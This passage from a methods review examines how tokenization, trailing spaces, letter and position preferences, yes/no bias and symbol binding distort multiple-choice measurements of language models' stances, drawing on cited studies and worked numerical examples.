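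In English, a prompt that ends with a complete word and no trailing space generally avoids cutting a token in two. Chinese has no spaces between words, and 14 to 25% of word boundaries fall inside a token, depending on the tokenizer. A moral question translated into Chinese can therefore end with a complete word and still split a token.

### A worked example

Suppose that the yes-or-no version of the gambling question ends with "Answer:" and that a base model gives the following probabilities, again invented: " Yes" 0.20, "Yes" 0.02, " yes" 0.03, " No" 0.15, " no" 0.14 and "No" 0.01. The model's apparent opinion depends on which tokens the researcher reads:

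| Tokens read | Yes | No | Share for yes | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| " Yes" and " No" | 0.20 | 0.15 | 57% | 0.29 |
| " yes" and " no" | 0.03 | 0.14 | 18% | −1.54 |
| "Yes" and "No" | 0.02 | 0.01 | 67% | 0.69 |
| All six | 0.25 | 0.30 | 45% | −0.18 |

The usual comparison, " Yes" against " No", suggests that the model leans towards yes, but the six tokens together suggest a slight lean towards no. A researcher who read only the lower-case tokens would report a firm no from the same run.

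The error arises in the same way as with "acceptable" and "wrong": " Yes" has 80% of the probability for yes, but " No" has only 50% of the probability for no. This shifts the log-odds by log(0.8/0.5), or 0.47, from −0.18 to 0.29. If " No" had also had 80% of the probability for no, the effect of the split would have cancelled out. Its probability would have been 0.24, and the single-token share 0.20/0.44, or 45%, the same as the pooled share.

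The fractions are probably unequal, because " No" and " no" can begin phrases such as "no idea" or "no reason to", and "yes" has fewer uses of this kind. This is also a problem for pooling, since the pooled share of 45% is too low if part of the 0.14 for " no" belongs to "no idea". A researcher can exclude such phrases by scoring each answer together with an ending, such as a full stop or a line break.

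### What the space does to test scores

*Mind the Gap* measured how the space affects letter scoring. It tested 15 open models, with 2.7 to 72 billion parameters, on the 14,042 questions of MMLU without solved examples. Four of the models are labeled instruction-tuned. One setup ended the prompt with "Answer: " and compared the tokens "A", "B", "C" and "D". The other ended it with "Answer:" and compared " A", " B", " C" and " D".

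Published work uses both methods. According to *Mind the Gap*, Santurkar and colleagues put the space in the prompt for their 2023 study of language models' opinions, while the creators of MMLU left it out. The argument for scoring the bare letter is that the same token starts that option's line in the list, so the model could copy it. Scoring the letter with the space matches what the tokenizer produces when the answer follows the colon in normal text.

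The normal tokenization won. These are some of the results, with accuracy in percent and calibration error in percentage points:

| Model | Accuracy, "A" | Accuracy, " A" | Calibration error, "A" | Calibration error, " A" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.47 | 63.93 | 2.58 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.25 | 57.95 | 7.40 | 1.74 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 23.65 | 24.39 | 12.00 | 4.05 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.31 | 82.60 | 3.91 | 4.87 |
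| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.93 | 83.24 | 1.10 | 0.72 |

All 15 models did better with " A" than with "A", 13 of them by a statistically significant margin. The top-ranked model also changed, from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct without the space to Qwen 2.5 72B with it.

The calibration error measures the difference between a model's confidence and its accuracy. To calculate it, the researchers sorted the answers into ten groups by the share of the chosen letter, took the difference between each group's average share and its fraction of correct answers, and averaged these differences. With " A", the error fell for 12 of the 15 models.

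On five other tests the differences were sometimes much larger. The biggest was 11.7 points, for Qwen 2.5 72B, whose accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 63.3% to 75.0% in the paper's full results. The paper's text places this gain on HellaSwag, but the full results show accuracy there rising only from 76.7% to 78.0%.

For Llama 3.1 8B, five solved examples reduced the MMLU gap only from 2.5 to 1.9 points. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, the gap shrank to 0.5 points and was no longer significant. Numbering the options from 1 to 4 removed the gap, and both setups scored 62.21%. Llama 3.1's tokenizer never merges a space with a digit, so it turns " 1" into a space and a "1". The model therefore receives the same tokens in both setups, and its answer is scored on the same token. Numbering the options would not offer this protection with a tokenizer that merges spaces and digits.

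The researchers also put a space before each listed letter so that it matched the answer token, as Gu and colleagues recommend. With " A" as the answer token, Llama 3.1 8B scored 63.25%, slightly below its 63.93% without the match. For this model at least, ending the prompt naturally mattered more than matching the tokens.

*Mind the Gap* concludes that the space matters more than the order of the options. This is true for accuracy, since five random shuffles moved Llama 3.1 8B's score by about one point. But a preference for one letter makes some answers right and others wrong, so much of its effect can cancel out in an accuracy score and still affect the answer to a single moral question.

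The study measured accuracy, not stance, and it doesn't report how a model's probability divides between "A" and " A" after the same prompt. Still, two of its results suggest that stance research should be careful about spacing. Llama 3.1 8B gained about 345 correct answers on MMLU, so its choice must have changed on at least that many questions. GPT-Neo's result is more relevant because the model guesses in both setups. If the average share of its favourite letter was about 12 points above its accuracy, that letter received roughly 36% of the probability, compared with roughly 28% by the same estimate for the spaced letters. On a moral question, a trailing space could make a model with no usable preference look more decided.

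### One token, several tokens or an open bracket

The simplest remedy is to read only the most natural token for each answer, which means ending the prompt with "Answer:", without a trailing space, and comparing " A" with " B". This is probably enough for letters, because the list shows capitals and a lower-case answer would be odd. But when the answers are words, probability is still split between " Yes" and " yes".

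Pooling adds up the probabilities of all the versions of an answer. It requires no further run of the model, but the researcher has to decide which versions to include. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, pool "Yes" with " Yes". In the worked example, that would give 0.22 for yes and 0.16 for no, a 58% share for yes. The share falls to 45% only if the pool also includes the lower-case tokens, because the imbalance in this example comes from capitalization, not the space.

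A third option is to end the prompt with an open bracket, as Tice and colleagues did with "Choice: (". Text after an open bracket normally starts without a space, so the natural continuation is the letter without a leading space. The bracket also makes it clear that a label comes next, whereas " A" after a colon could begin a sentence such as "A friend would step in".

An open bracket can be a partial token, though. Xu and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B a piece of Python code to repeat and ended the prompt after "def reverse_words(". The correct continuation was "s)", but the model closed the bracket immediately. Its tokenizer treats "(s" as a single token, so a lone "(" suggested that no "s" would follow. When the prompt ended before the bracket, the model continued correctly.

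The same could happen with "(A". This would be especially harmful if a tokenizer had a single token for "(A" but not for "(B", because splitting "(A" between the prompt and the answer would lower the probability of that option only, which could be mistaken for a letter preference. A space before the bracket, as in "Choice: (", may prevent the merge because the bracket can join the space instead. A researcher can check by tokenizing the prompt together with each answer and seeing where the token boundaries fall. Brackets in the list of options do not help if the prompt still stops at the colon. *Mind the Gap* tried labels such as "(A)" in the list, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.07% with the space in the prompt and 64.18% without it.

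For a stance question, it makes sense to compute both the single-token share and the pooled share, since both come from the same run. If the leading answer differs between them, as in the worked example, the single-token result depends on which spelling is counted.

### What evaluation libraries do

Most researchers leave these details to a software library, such as the widely used lm-evaluation-harness. According to its tutorial, *Your First Task*, the harness inserts one space between the prompt and the answer by default, and users should not add their own. Its reference page, *LM Base Class*, puts such spaces in the answer, so the model scores " world" after "hello". The code also moves any spaces at the end of the prompt to the start of the answer before tokenizing. The default therefore matches the better setup in *Mind the Gap*.

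The harness, however, scores one string per option and does not pool different versions of an answer. The tutorial's yes-or-no example lists only lowercase "no" and "yes". Scoring the worked example this way would give the 18% share. To get the pooled share, a user has to enter each version as a separate option and add up the probabilities.

Tokenization can also distort comparisons between a base model and the assistant built from it. Prompts for assistants are formatted with a chat template, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns. The harness's guide to *Chat Templates* explains that the software drops the space before the answer when it applies such a template. This is reasonable, because an assistant's reply starts directly after a marker, but the harness then measures the probability of " yes" for the base model and "yes" for the assistant. Part of an apparent change in values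 after further training could therefore be a change in how probability is split between the two tokens. The harness's *Task Configuration Reference* lists settings for the text between prompt and answer and for the text at the end of the prompt, so a researcher can at least see and control the spacing.

Other libraries handle the space in their own ways. Aleph Alpha's *Source code for eval_framework.tasks.task_style* scores letters with a space in front and has a setting that adds the same space to the labels in the list. MosaicML's *Source code for composer.datasets.in_context_learning_evaluation* tests each tokenizer by encoding " a". If the result is a single token, the answer needs a space in front. According to a comment in the code, this should be the case for tokenizers like GPT-2's but not for those built with SentencePiece, another common tokenizer program. Researchers can therefore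 compare results from two libraries only if they know which tokens each one scored.

### One string, several token sequences

"Yes" can also be split into the tokens "Y" and "es". The probability of a string is the sum over all the token sequences that spell it, but the usual score includes only one of them. For most models the omission is negligible. In the "processing" example, the alternative sequence would add one part in 30 million to the total. That is a single case, but alternative sequences are generally improbable because the training text contains only the sequences that the tokenizer normally produces.

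Some developers deliberately vary how text is split into tokens during training. DeepSeek-V3's developers, for example, randomly split some tokens made of several punctuation marks. Xu and colleagues caution that using this technique more widely might spread a string's probability over many token sequences. For models trained without it, a researcher can ignore alternative ways of splitting an answer as long as the boundary between prompt and answer falls between two tokens.

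If the border has to fall inside a token, token healing can help by removing the last token of the prompt and making the model begin its continuation with the removed characters. On the repetition task, it raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 15% to 99% in Chinese, from 16% to 83% in German and from 5% to 94% in code. ByteSampler, which considers every token sequence that could cover the prompt, reached 100% in all three and needed about one extra pass through the model or less. Xu and colleagues measured these results on generated text and did not compute answer probabilities with either method.

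The end of an answer can also distort its score. *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (2024) gives the example of "mat" and "matron". If the tokenizer splits " matron" into " mat" and "ron", the probability of " mat" includes every case in which "ron" follows, so "mat" can never score lower than "matron". The paper proposes counting the space after a word as part of its probability, instead of the space before it. The overlap depends on the tokenizer. In Llama-3.2-1B, " processing" is a single token, so the score of " processin" does not include it. After "natural language", the model gives " processing" a probability of 0.788 and " processin" about 0.00001.

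Survey scales can have the same overlap. In answer-text scoring, "agree" always gets at least as much probability as "agree somewhat", because "agree somewhat" begins with "agree". Unless the researcher also scores a full stop or line break after each option, the shorter answer scores higher even when the model is more likely to give the longer one as its full answer.

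## Preference for particular letters, answer words and positions

Even when each answer is a single letter, a model can favour an option for reasons other than its content. It may have a letter preference, favouring a label such as A whatever option it marks and wherever it appears in the list. It may also have a position preference, favouring an option because of its place in the list, regardless of its label.

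### Why an ordinary list cannot tell letter from place

A normally comes first and D last, so a preference for the letter D and a preference for the last option lead to the same choices. In *PageRecall* (2026), a study of question answering over research papers, a system answered 50 questions and chose A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times, although the correct answers were probably spread about evenly. Either preference would explain these counts.

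Shuffling the answers while keeping the letters in alphabetical order cannot separate a preference for a letter from a preference for a position. In *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Khatun and Brown (2024) asked 26 small models, ten of them base models, whether each of 885 statements was true. A meant yes, B no, C unsure and D "prefer not to answer". Judging by the letter probabilities, 17 of the models chose A always or nearly always. Taken at face value, they agreed with almost every conspiracy theory and stereotype in the set. When Khatun and Brown shuffled the answers, 13 of the 17 stopped favouring yes, so they had been choosing either the letter A or the first option. The other four kept answering yes. Khatun and Brown suggest that the 13 may take the first option they see, or may favour "A" because it is also a common English word.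 For 17 of the 26 models, the combined probability of the four letters was practically zero, and 15 of these models gave the same letter for nearly every statement.

To separate the two preferences, a researcher needs lists in which the letters are out of order. Take the gambling dilemma again. Let *c* be the log-odds for freezing the account that come from content alone, ℓ the advantage of the letter A over B, and *p* the advantage of first place over second. If the three simply add up, the four possible lists give the following log-odds, with invented values in the last column:

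| List | Log-odds for freezing | *c* = 0.2, ℓ = 0.5, *p* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| A. gamble, B. freeze | *c* − ℓ − *p* | −0.4 |
| A. freeze, B. gamble | *c* + ℓ + *p* | 0.8 |
| B. freeze, A. gamble | *c* − ℓ + *p* | −0.2 |
| B. gamble, A. freeze | *c* + ℓ − *p* | 0.6 |

The values for the two ordinary lists, −0.4 and 0.8, average 0.2, which is the content preference. Half their difference is 0.6, which is the sum of ℓ and *p*. A model with no letter preference and a position preference of 0.6 would give the same two values. The list that starts with "B. freeze" separates ℓ from *p*. It puts freezing first, as the list with the value 0.8 does, so the drop from 0.8 to −0.2 can only come from the letter. Half of that drop, 0.5, is ℓ.

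*Unveiling Selection Biases* (2024) measures sensitivity to letters by reversing the letters while leaving the option texts in place, and sensitivity to order by moving each text together with its letter. Both methods produce lists that run from B to A. Such lists are unusual, and a base model may handle them worse for that reason alone.

### The case for letters

The most detailed study is *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, by Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023). They tested 20 models on MMLU, ARC Challenge and CommonsenseQA. Nine were base models from the Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon families, and the rest were assistants, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers used letter scoring for the open models.

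They first moved every correct answer on MMLU to the same letter, without solved examples in the prompt. The first three models in this table are base models, and the figures are accuracy in percent:

| Model | Original order | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| Falcon-40B | 51.8 | 46.3 | 45.2 | 64.8 | 47.9 |
| Llama-2-70B | 64.0 | 61.5 | 68.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 |
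| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |

Llama-30B's accuracy rises by 15 points when the correct answer is always at A and falls by 12 when it is always at D. It scores 14 points below GPT-3.5 Turbo with the options in their original order, but overtakes it when the correct answer is always at A. On a sample of 1,000 questions with 250 correct answers at each letter, Llama-30B chose A 34.6% of the time, B 27.3%, C 22.3% and D 15.8%.

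Counts like these are misleading if a test has more correct answers at A than at D, so Zheng and colleagues measure the preference by the standard deviation of the letters' recalls. The recall of A is the percentage of questions with the correct answer at A that the model gets right. A model without a preference has about the same recall for every letter. A model that always answers A to four-option questions has recalls of 100, 0, 0 and 0, which give a standard deviation of 43.3.

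A given model preferred roughly the same letters across subjects, and Llama-30B preferred A and B on all three tests. Models trained on the same data did not all prefer the same letter.

Zheng and colleagues ran two ablations to find out whether the letter or its position caused the preference. In one, they shuffled the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C. If the model preferred only positions, shuffling would spread that preference over all the letters and even out their recalls, but the imbalance barely changed. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the standard deviation of the recalls went from 5.5 to 5.1 on MMLU and from 3.3 to 3.7 on ARC Challenge. In the other ablation, they removed the letters and had the model choose among the option texts, which lowered the standard deviation to 1.0 on MMLU and 0.6 on ARC Challenge.

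Removing the letters had a more mixed effect on the nine base models. These are the MMLU results without solved examples:

| Base model | Standard deviation, letters | Standard deviation, no letters | Accuracy, letters | Accuracy, no letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 18.5 | 5.2 | 33.7 | 33.4 |
| Llama-13B | 17.4 | 2.6 | 34.6 | 29.1 |
| Llama-30B | 8.5 | 7.0 | 53.1 | 49.3 |
| Llama-65B | 8.3 | 3.6 | 56.9 | 51.4 |
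| Llama-2-7B | 23.0 | 11.2 | 35.8 | 37.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 7.5 | 9.6 | 50.8 | 44.7 |
| Llama-2-70B | 4.1 | 4.9 | 64.0 | 58.9 |
| Falcon-7B | 24.2 | 12.6 | 24.7 | 30.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 6.7 | 6.1 | 51.8 | 44.2 |

Removing the letters cuts the nine models' average standard deviation by about half, from 13.1 to 7.0. Llama-30B and Falcon-40B keep most of theirs. The standard deviation rises slightly for the two larger Llama 2 models, although it falls for both on CommonsenseQA. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a preference for letters is the main cause of the bias, and that position preference exists but varies irregularly between models and tests. They suggest that the two preferences may partly cancel out in the Llama 2 models, so that removing the letters exposes the position preference.

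This conclusion is less secure for base models than for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Zheng and colleagues tabulate figures for shuffled letters only for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The evidence on base models comes mainly from removing the letters, which also meant comparing the length-corrected probabilities of whole option texts instead of comparing letters. Some of the drop could come from this change in scoring.

In Zheng and colleagues' experiments without solved examples, dropping the letters lowered accuracy by an average of 2.1 points on MMLU and 7.0 on CommonsenseQA over the 20 models. With five solved examples, it raised average accuracy on all three tests, by 1.2 to 4.0 points. They nevertheless advise against dropping the letters because, they say, accuracy usually falls.

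### The case for places

Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, reached the opposite ranking. He hid the questions in a Ukrainian examination for judges to measure how many a model could answer from the options alone. In such a test, a model that favors one position can appear to recognize the right answer. Llama 3.1 8B chose A for 92% of the items and scored 29.2%, which is above the 25% expected from guessing only because A was correct 29% of the time.

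To separate habit from recognition, Ovcharov put the correct answer in each of the four places in turn. Suppose that a model ignores content and chooses place *j* with probability *q*ⱼ. Its accuracy when the correct answer is in place *j* is then simply *q*ⱼ. The model always chooses one of the places, so the four accuracies must add up to 1:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{4} P(\text{correct} \mid \text{correct answer in place } j) = \sum_{j=1}^{4} q_j = 1$$

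This holds however strong the model's position preference is, and a sum above 1 means that the model made some use of content. Ovcharov ran the test on 400 items with three hosted assistants. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the last position 45% of the time and the first position 8% of the time. Its accuracy was 12% when the correct answer came first and 65% when it came last. The sum was 1.43, so it made some use of content despite its strong preference. Amazon's Nova Pro had a weaker preference, and its sum of 1.09 was too close to 1 to show any use of content. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had almost no preference, and its sum was 2.01.

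The test also works with the question visible. The four accuracies of Llama-30B in Zheng and colleagues' experiment add up to 2.14, so content strongly influenced its choices despite its preference for A.

Comparing the two orders does not require a correct answer, because a researcher can follow any one option through the list. In the first version of the gambling dilemma, the share for freezing the account was 40% in one order and 60% in the other. These add up to 100%, so the model had no preference between the actions. In the version where letter bias masked a preference, the shares were 50% and 80%. These add up to 130%, so the model leaned towards freezing. Researchers have to add the shares separately for each question, because across a whole survey, a preference for an option in one question can cancel a preference against it in another.

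Ovcharov then replaced the Latin letters with Cyrillic letters and with the digits 1 to 4. He reasoned that a preference for particular tokens should change when the tokens changed. Sonnet chose the first position at nearly the same rate with Latin letters (9.2%), Cyrillic letters (9.8%) and digits (9.0%). Its rate for the last position changed more, from 41.5% with Latin letters to 47.7% with Cyrillic letters and 31.0% with digits. He concludes that on these items the bias is "positional first and token-dependent second".

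### Why the two studies disagree

A, the Cyrillic А and 1 are different tokens, so Ovcharov's result makes a preference tied to one particular token unlikely as the main cause. But each is also the first label of a familiar sequence, so the relabelling test cannot distinguish a model that avoids the first position from one that avoids whichever label starts a sequence. Only labels out of order, as in Zheng and colleagues' shuffled lists, could separate the two.

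The models also differ. Zheng and colleagues used base models and assistants from 2023 and mostly read letter probabilities, while Ovcharov used much newer assistants and read the letters they wrote. His items are in Ukrainian and leave out the question, so the model has little to go on except the wording of the options and its own biases. His results therefore don't show how a base model behaves when it is given the full question in English, and Zheng and colleagues' evidence is more relevant to that case.

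Other attempts to separate the two causes have not shown which is stronger either. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) replaced the letters with rare symbols that have no natural order, then shuffled only the symbols in one experiment and only the option texts in another. The bias changed unpredictably in both. *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (2023) attributes the effect to position combined with the model's uncertainty between its top choices, but Zheng and colleagues object that this study never tested what the letters contribute. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, describes the direction of the bias as disputed and its size as well established.

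The two sides disagree less than their summaries suggest. Zheng and colleagues found position effects that persisted in several base models, and changing the labels altered Sonnet's preference for the last option by up to 17 percentage points. Researchers who drop the letters from a moral survey therefore still need to vary the order of the options, and a preference measured with A and B may not hold for 1 and 2.

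### "Yes", "no" and well-known names

Models can prefer one answer even on yes-or-no questions, which have no list of options. Bhatt and Ivanova measured such preferences in 12 models from the Falcon 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families. Six are base models and six are their instruction-tuned versions, so each pair shows what the further training changed. They used about 6,600 yes-or-no questions, 12,000 questions on whether one sentence follows from another (with the labels 0, 1 and 2), and 12,000 questions from MMLU.

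Their measure is the total variation distance between the model's answers and an even distribution, which is what the correct answers had:

$$\text{TVD} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{x} \left| G(x) - M(x) \right|$$

Here *G*(*x*) is the fraction of correct answers with label *x*, and *M*(*x*) is the fraction of the model's answers with that label. The distance is the smallest fraction of answers the model would have to change to use all labels equally. With two labels, a distance of 0.2 means the model gives one label 70% of the time and the other 30%.

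All 12 models leaned towards "No". These are the results for the smaller Llama 3.1 pair, with one line of instruction and two solved examples in the prompt:

| Test | Distance, base | Distance, instruction-tuned | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (yes/no) | 0.203 | 0.159 | 74.2 | 78.8 |
| Reading comprehension (yes/no) | 0.410 | 0.131 | 59.0 | 86.6 |
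| Everyday situations (yes/no) | 0.305 | 0.122 | 65.9 | 75.0 |
| MMLU humanities (A–D) | 0.125 | 0.086 | 52.5 | 57.6 |
| MMLU social science (A–D) | 0.038 | 0.021 | 69.7 | 72.6 |

On reading comprehension, the base model gave the same answer to 91% of the questions. Bhatt and Ivanova's correction, RBCorr, computes the average log-probability of "Yes" and of "No" over about 100 questions with evenly distributed correct answers, then subtracts each word's average from its log-probability on all other questions. This raised the base model's accuracy from 59% to 88%. The model could already tell most of the true statements from the false ones, but its bias towards one word had hidden this. The two solved examples may have added to the bias.

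A bias towards "no" can make a model appear permissive when asked "Is it wrong to let the friend gamble?" and strict when asked "Is it acceptable to let the friend gamble?" RBCorr can't correct this directly, because nobody can select 100 moral questions with evenly distributed correct answers. Using the averages from a quiz instead is risky. When Bhatt and Ivanova applied averages from one test to another, the correction kept at least 80% of its benefit in only 22% of cases, and in only 10% when they applied them across prompts or across models.

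Models may also prefer well-known names. Letter scoring doesn't prevent this, because the model still reads the names in the list of options. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, scored 22 open models on quiz questions and varied the popularity of the wrong answers, measured by Wikipedia page views. When all the wrong answers were better known than the correct one, DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose one of the two best-known options 66% of the time, compared with 50% when the wrong answers were picked at random.

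This evidence is weak because, with such a list, every mistake is by design a choice of a better-known name. This also inflates the correlation between fame and error that the paper emphasizes. Accuracy is the fairer comparison, and it hardly changed. DeepSeek-V2-Lite got 31.2% right with random wrong answers and 31.1% with famous ones, and Llama-3-8B went from 44.9% to 45.5%. Famous names may affect which wrong answer the models choose without making them wrong much more often. A political question has no correct answer, so a preference for the better-known party or politician would directly affect the result.

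### Counting changed answers without an answer key

Recall can't measure letter preference on stance questions, because they have no correct answers. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) describes a measure that doesn't need them. The model answers each question once for every rotation of its options (ABCD, DABC and so on), so each option appears once at each letter. If the model always chooses the same option, it chooses each letter once. Only questions on which its choice changes can make the letter counts uneven.

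The flip rate is the fraction of questions on which the chosen option changes between rotations. The skew is the standard deviation of the letter shares among those questions alone. Ok and colleagues prove that the standard deviation over all answers is the product of the two:

$$\text{SD of all letter shares} = \text{flip rate} \times \text{skew}$$

Suppose two models each answer 100 two-option questions in both orders, and both choose A in 70% of their answers. The first model keeps its choice on 60 questions and answers A in both orders on the other 40, so its flip rate is 0.4 and its skew is 0.5. The second keeps its choice on 20 questions, answers A in both orders on 60 and answers B in both orders on 20, so its flip rate is 0.8 and its skew is 0.25. The product of flip rate and skew is 0.2 for both. Counting letters would make the two models look equally biased, although a survey can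 use 60 answers from the first and only 20 from the second.

Ok and colleagues applied this to 41 open models, 13 of them base models, on 12 tests. For a subset with four options, they ran all 24 orders. The choice changed on 37.7% of the questions over the four rotations and on 47.2% over all 24 orders, so an answer that stays the same over the rotations can still change under another order. Because the letters always stayed in sequence, the skew combines letter and position preference.

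### Whether scale has reduced the effect

On knowledge tests, larger base models are less biased in most comparisons. In Zheng and colleagues' table, the standard deviation on MMLU falls with size in all three model families. In Llama 2, for example, it falls from 23.0 for the smallest model to 4.1 for the largest. Bhatt and Ivanova also found that larger and instruction-tuned versions usually spread their answers more evenly.

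Newer small base models still favor particular letters. By Bhatt and Ivanova's measure, the letter counts of Llama-30B, from 2023, are 0.12 away from an even distribution. Those of Llama 3.1 8B, released a year later, are between 0.04 and 0.15 away on the four parts of MMLU. The two results are only roughly comparable because the newer model had two solved examples in its prompt.

Among assistants, position bias does not shrink steadily with model size. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the correct MMLU answers to each letter in turn and recorded the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy. With direct answers and no examples, the gap was 15.3 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 6.6 for Qwen3-8B, 12.1 for Qwen3-235B, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Ok and colleagues found almost no position bias in GPT-6.1 Sol. Changing the order of the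 options altered 1.6% of its MMLU answers, about the same as the 1.7% that changed when the identical question was asked twice.

These gains may not carry over to questions about values. In Ok and colleagues' data, the flip rate falls consistently as accuracy rises (rank correlation −0.95), while the skew is only weakly related to accuracy (−0.33). The questions that flip are mostly those on which the two leading options have similar probabilities. The gap between those probabilities is smaller for a randomly chosen flipping question than for a randomly chosen stable one about 85% of the time. The most likely explanation is that better models flip less because they more often have a clear favourite, although Ok and colleagues caution that they have not shown the cause.

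A moral dilemma is meant to be a close call, so even a large base model may not clearly favour one option, and a small preference for a letter or position is then enough to decide its answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a recent and capable assistant, answered 74% of Ovcharov's harder items correctly with the question shown, but chose the last option almost half the time when he hid the question.

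## Where letter preference comes from

To answer by letter, a model has to favour one of the option texts and then output the letter beside it. The second step requires a skill called symbol binding. A model without this skill may still produce a letter, but its choice depends on which letter is likely for other reasons.

### Measuring symbol binding

Robinson, Rytting and Wingate introduced the term in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*. In their example, GPT-3 gave A the highest probability when the options were "Pizza", "Lollipop" and "French beans", in that order. It still gave A the highest probability when they reversed the list, so that A stood for French beans.

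They measure binding by asking each question with its options in every possible order and counting how often the model picks each option. The score, called the proportion of plurality agreement, is the share of orders in which the model picks its most frequent choice. Four options have 24 orders, so a model that picks the same option in 18 of them scores 75%. A model that always answers A scores 25%, the lowest possible value, because each option is at A in six of the orders. A model that picked at random would score about 35%, since it would usually pick one option more than six times by chance.

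GPT-2 scored close to 25% on 100 OpenBookQA questions. Robinson and colleagues treat 25% as the baseline, but random choices would score higher, which suggests that GPT-2 kept choosing the same letter or position. GPT-3 scored about half as high as two models that OpenAI built from it, Codex (trained further on code) and the largest InstructGPT (trained further to follow instructions). Adding solved examples to the prompt raised the scores.

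The three related models also show what binding does for accuracy. These are their results on OpenBookQA with five solved examples, in percent:

| Model | Answer text, best correction | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 57.4 | 41.4 |
| InstructGPT | 58.4 | 77.4 |
| Codex | 65.6 | 83.0 |

Codex's accuracy with letters is twice that of GPT-3, while its accuracy with answer text is only 8 points higher. Further training on Python files is unlikely to have taught Codex much school science, so most of the gain with letters probably comes from being better at binding letters to answers. Robinson and colleagues suggest that models learn binding from code because programs so often link names to values. However, a version of GPT-2 trained on code bound letters no better than GPT-2 itself, so code alone was not enough.

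### When the skill appears

Binding also differs between sizes of the same model. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested three sizes of Chinchilla, a base model from DeepMind, on MMLU with five solved examples. The 7-billion-parameter model got 26% right when scored by letter and 32% when scored by answer text, while the 70-billion-parameter model got 68% and 65%.

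They then removed the need for knowledge by asking which option was identical to a given word fragment, such as "concent". Only the largest model did better than chance. The two smaller models put their probability on the four letters, but their average loss (the negative log-probability of the correct letter) matched that of an even guess among the four. If the correct letters were evenly spread, a strong preference for one letter would have raised the loss. These models therefore lacked binding but showed little letter preference, so missing binding alone does not produce the preference.

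The ability to answer by letter can appear quite suddenly during training. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) used a similar test, in which the prompt states the answer ("Corn is yellow. What color is corn?") and then lists four lettered colours. All the models tested could write the colour itself. For the base model Olmo 0724 7B, accuracy by letter rose from near chance to almost 100% between training steps 80,000 and 100,000. The correct letter's lead was still small at that point, but it kept growing as training continued.

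Answer-text scoring starts to measure a model's knowledge earlier in pretraining than letter scoring does. Gu and colleagues tracked the MMLU scores of OLMo-7B-0424, an earlier release in the same series. Its letter scores stayed at chance until about 400 billion training tokens, although its answer-text scores were already informative. After that, the letter scores overtook the answer-text scores. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports a similar sequence in a model that could complete factual sentences by step 70,000 and answer multiple-choice questions by step 99,000. The model could verify statements only in the last stage of pretraining, which suggests that yes-or-no scoring may become usable even later than letter scoring.

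Because of this delay, the OLMES standard requires researchers to score every model with both letters and answer text and report the better result. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) applies this rule to a later generation of OLMo models. On ARC Challenge, the eight weakest of Gu and colleagues' 15 base models scored near chance with letters but above chance with answer text. Llama 3 70B, by contrast, scored 93.7% with letters and 69.0% with answer text. The rule needs an answer key, so it can't be used for stance questions.

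### The effect of exam-style training data

Size and training time matter partly because they expose a model to more exam questions. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) compared 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. With the same training compute, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU than older ones.

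Around that time, developers began to put instruction data into pretraining, to rewrite some of it as questions and answers, and to choose their data by its effect on test scores. To see whether this explained the lead, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained every model on the same set of about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests. The difference between old and new models became small and statistically insignificant. When they trained only the older models this way, they produced a lead similar to that of the newer models.

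The format of the test had the same effect. On ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, the newer models had a large lead when the questions listed lettered options, but no significant lead when the answer text was scored. On MMLU, their lead disappeared when the researchers switched from letters to answer text. The newer models were therefore better at answering in the required format, but did not know noticeably more than older models trained with the same amount of computation.

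The extra training also let smaller models score above chance on MMLU. Older models normally needed about 10²² arithmetic operations of training to do this, the scale of Pythia 6.9B. After 64,000 practice questions, they needed only about 6 × 10²⁰, the scale of Pythia 410M. Small models can evidently learn to answer by letter if they see enough examples.

The study measured accuracy and did not track which letters the models preferred. But it gives a reason to be wary of comparing values across generations of base models. If a newer model seems to hold firmer views than an older one in a letter-scored survey, the cause may be that its training data contained more exam questions.

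### How a letter reaches the output

Researchers have traced binding inside models that can do it. A language model processes text in layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward part, which transforms the information at each token separately. To find which components matter, researchers use activation patching. They run the model on two prompts, copy a component's output from one run into the other, and see how the answer changes.

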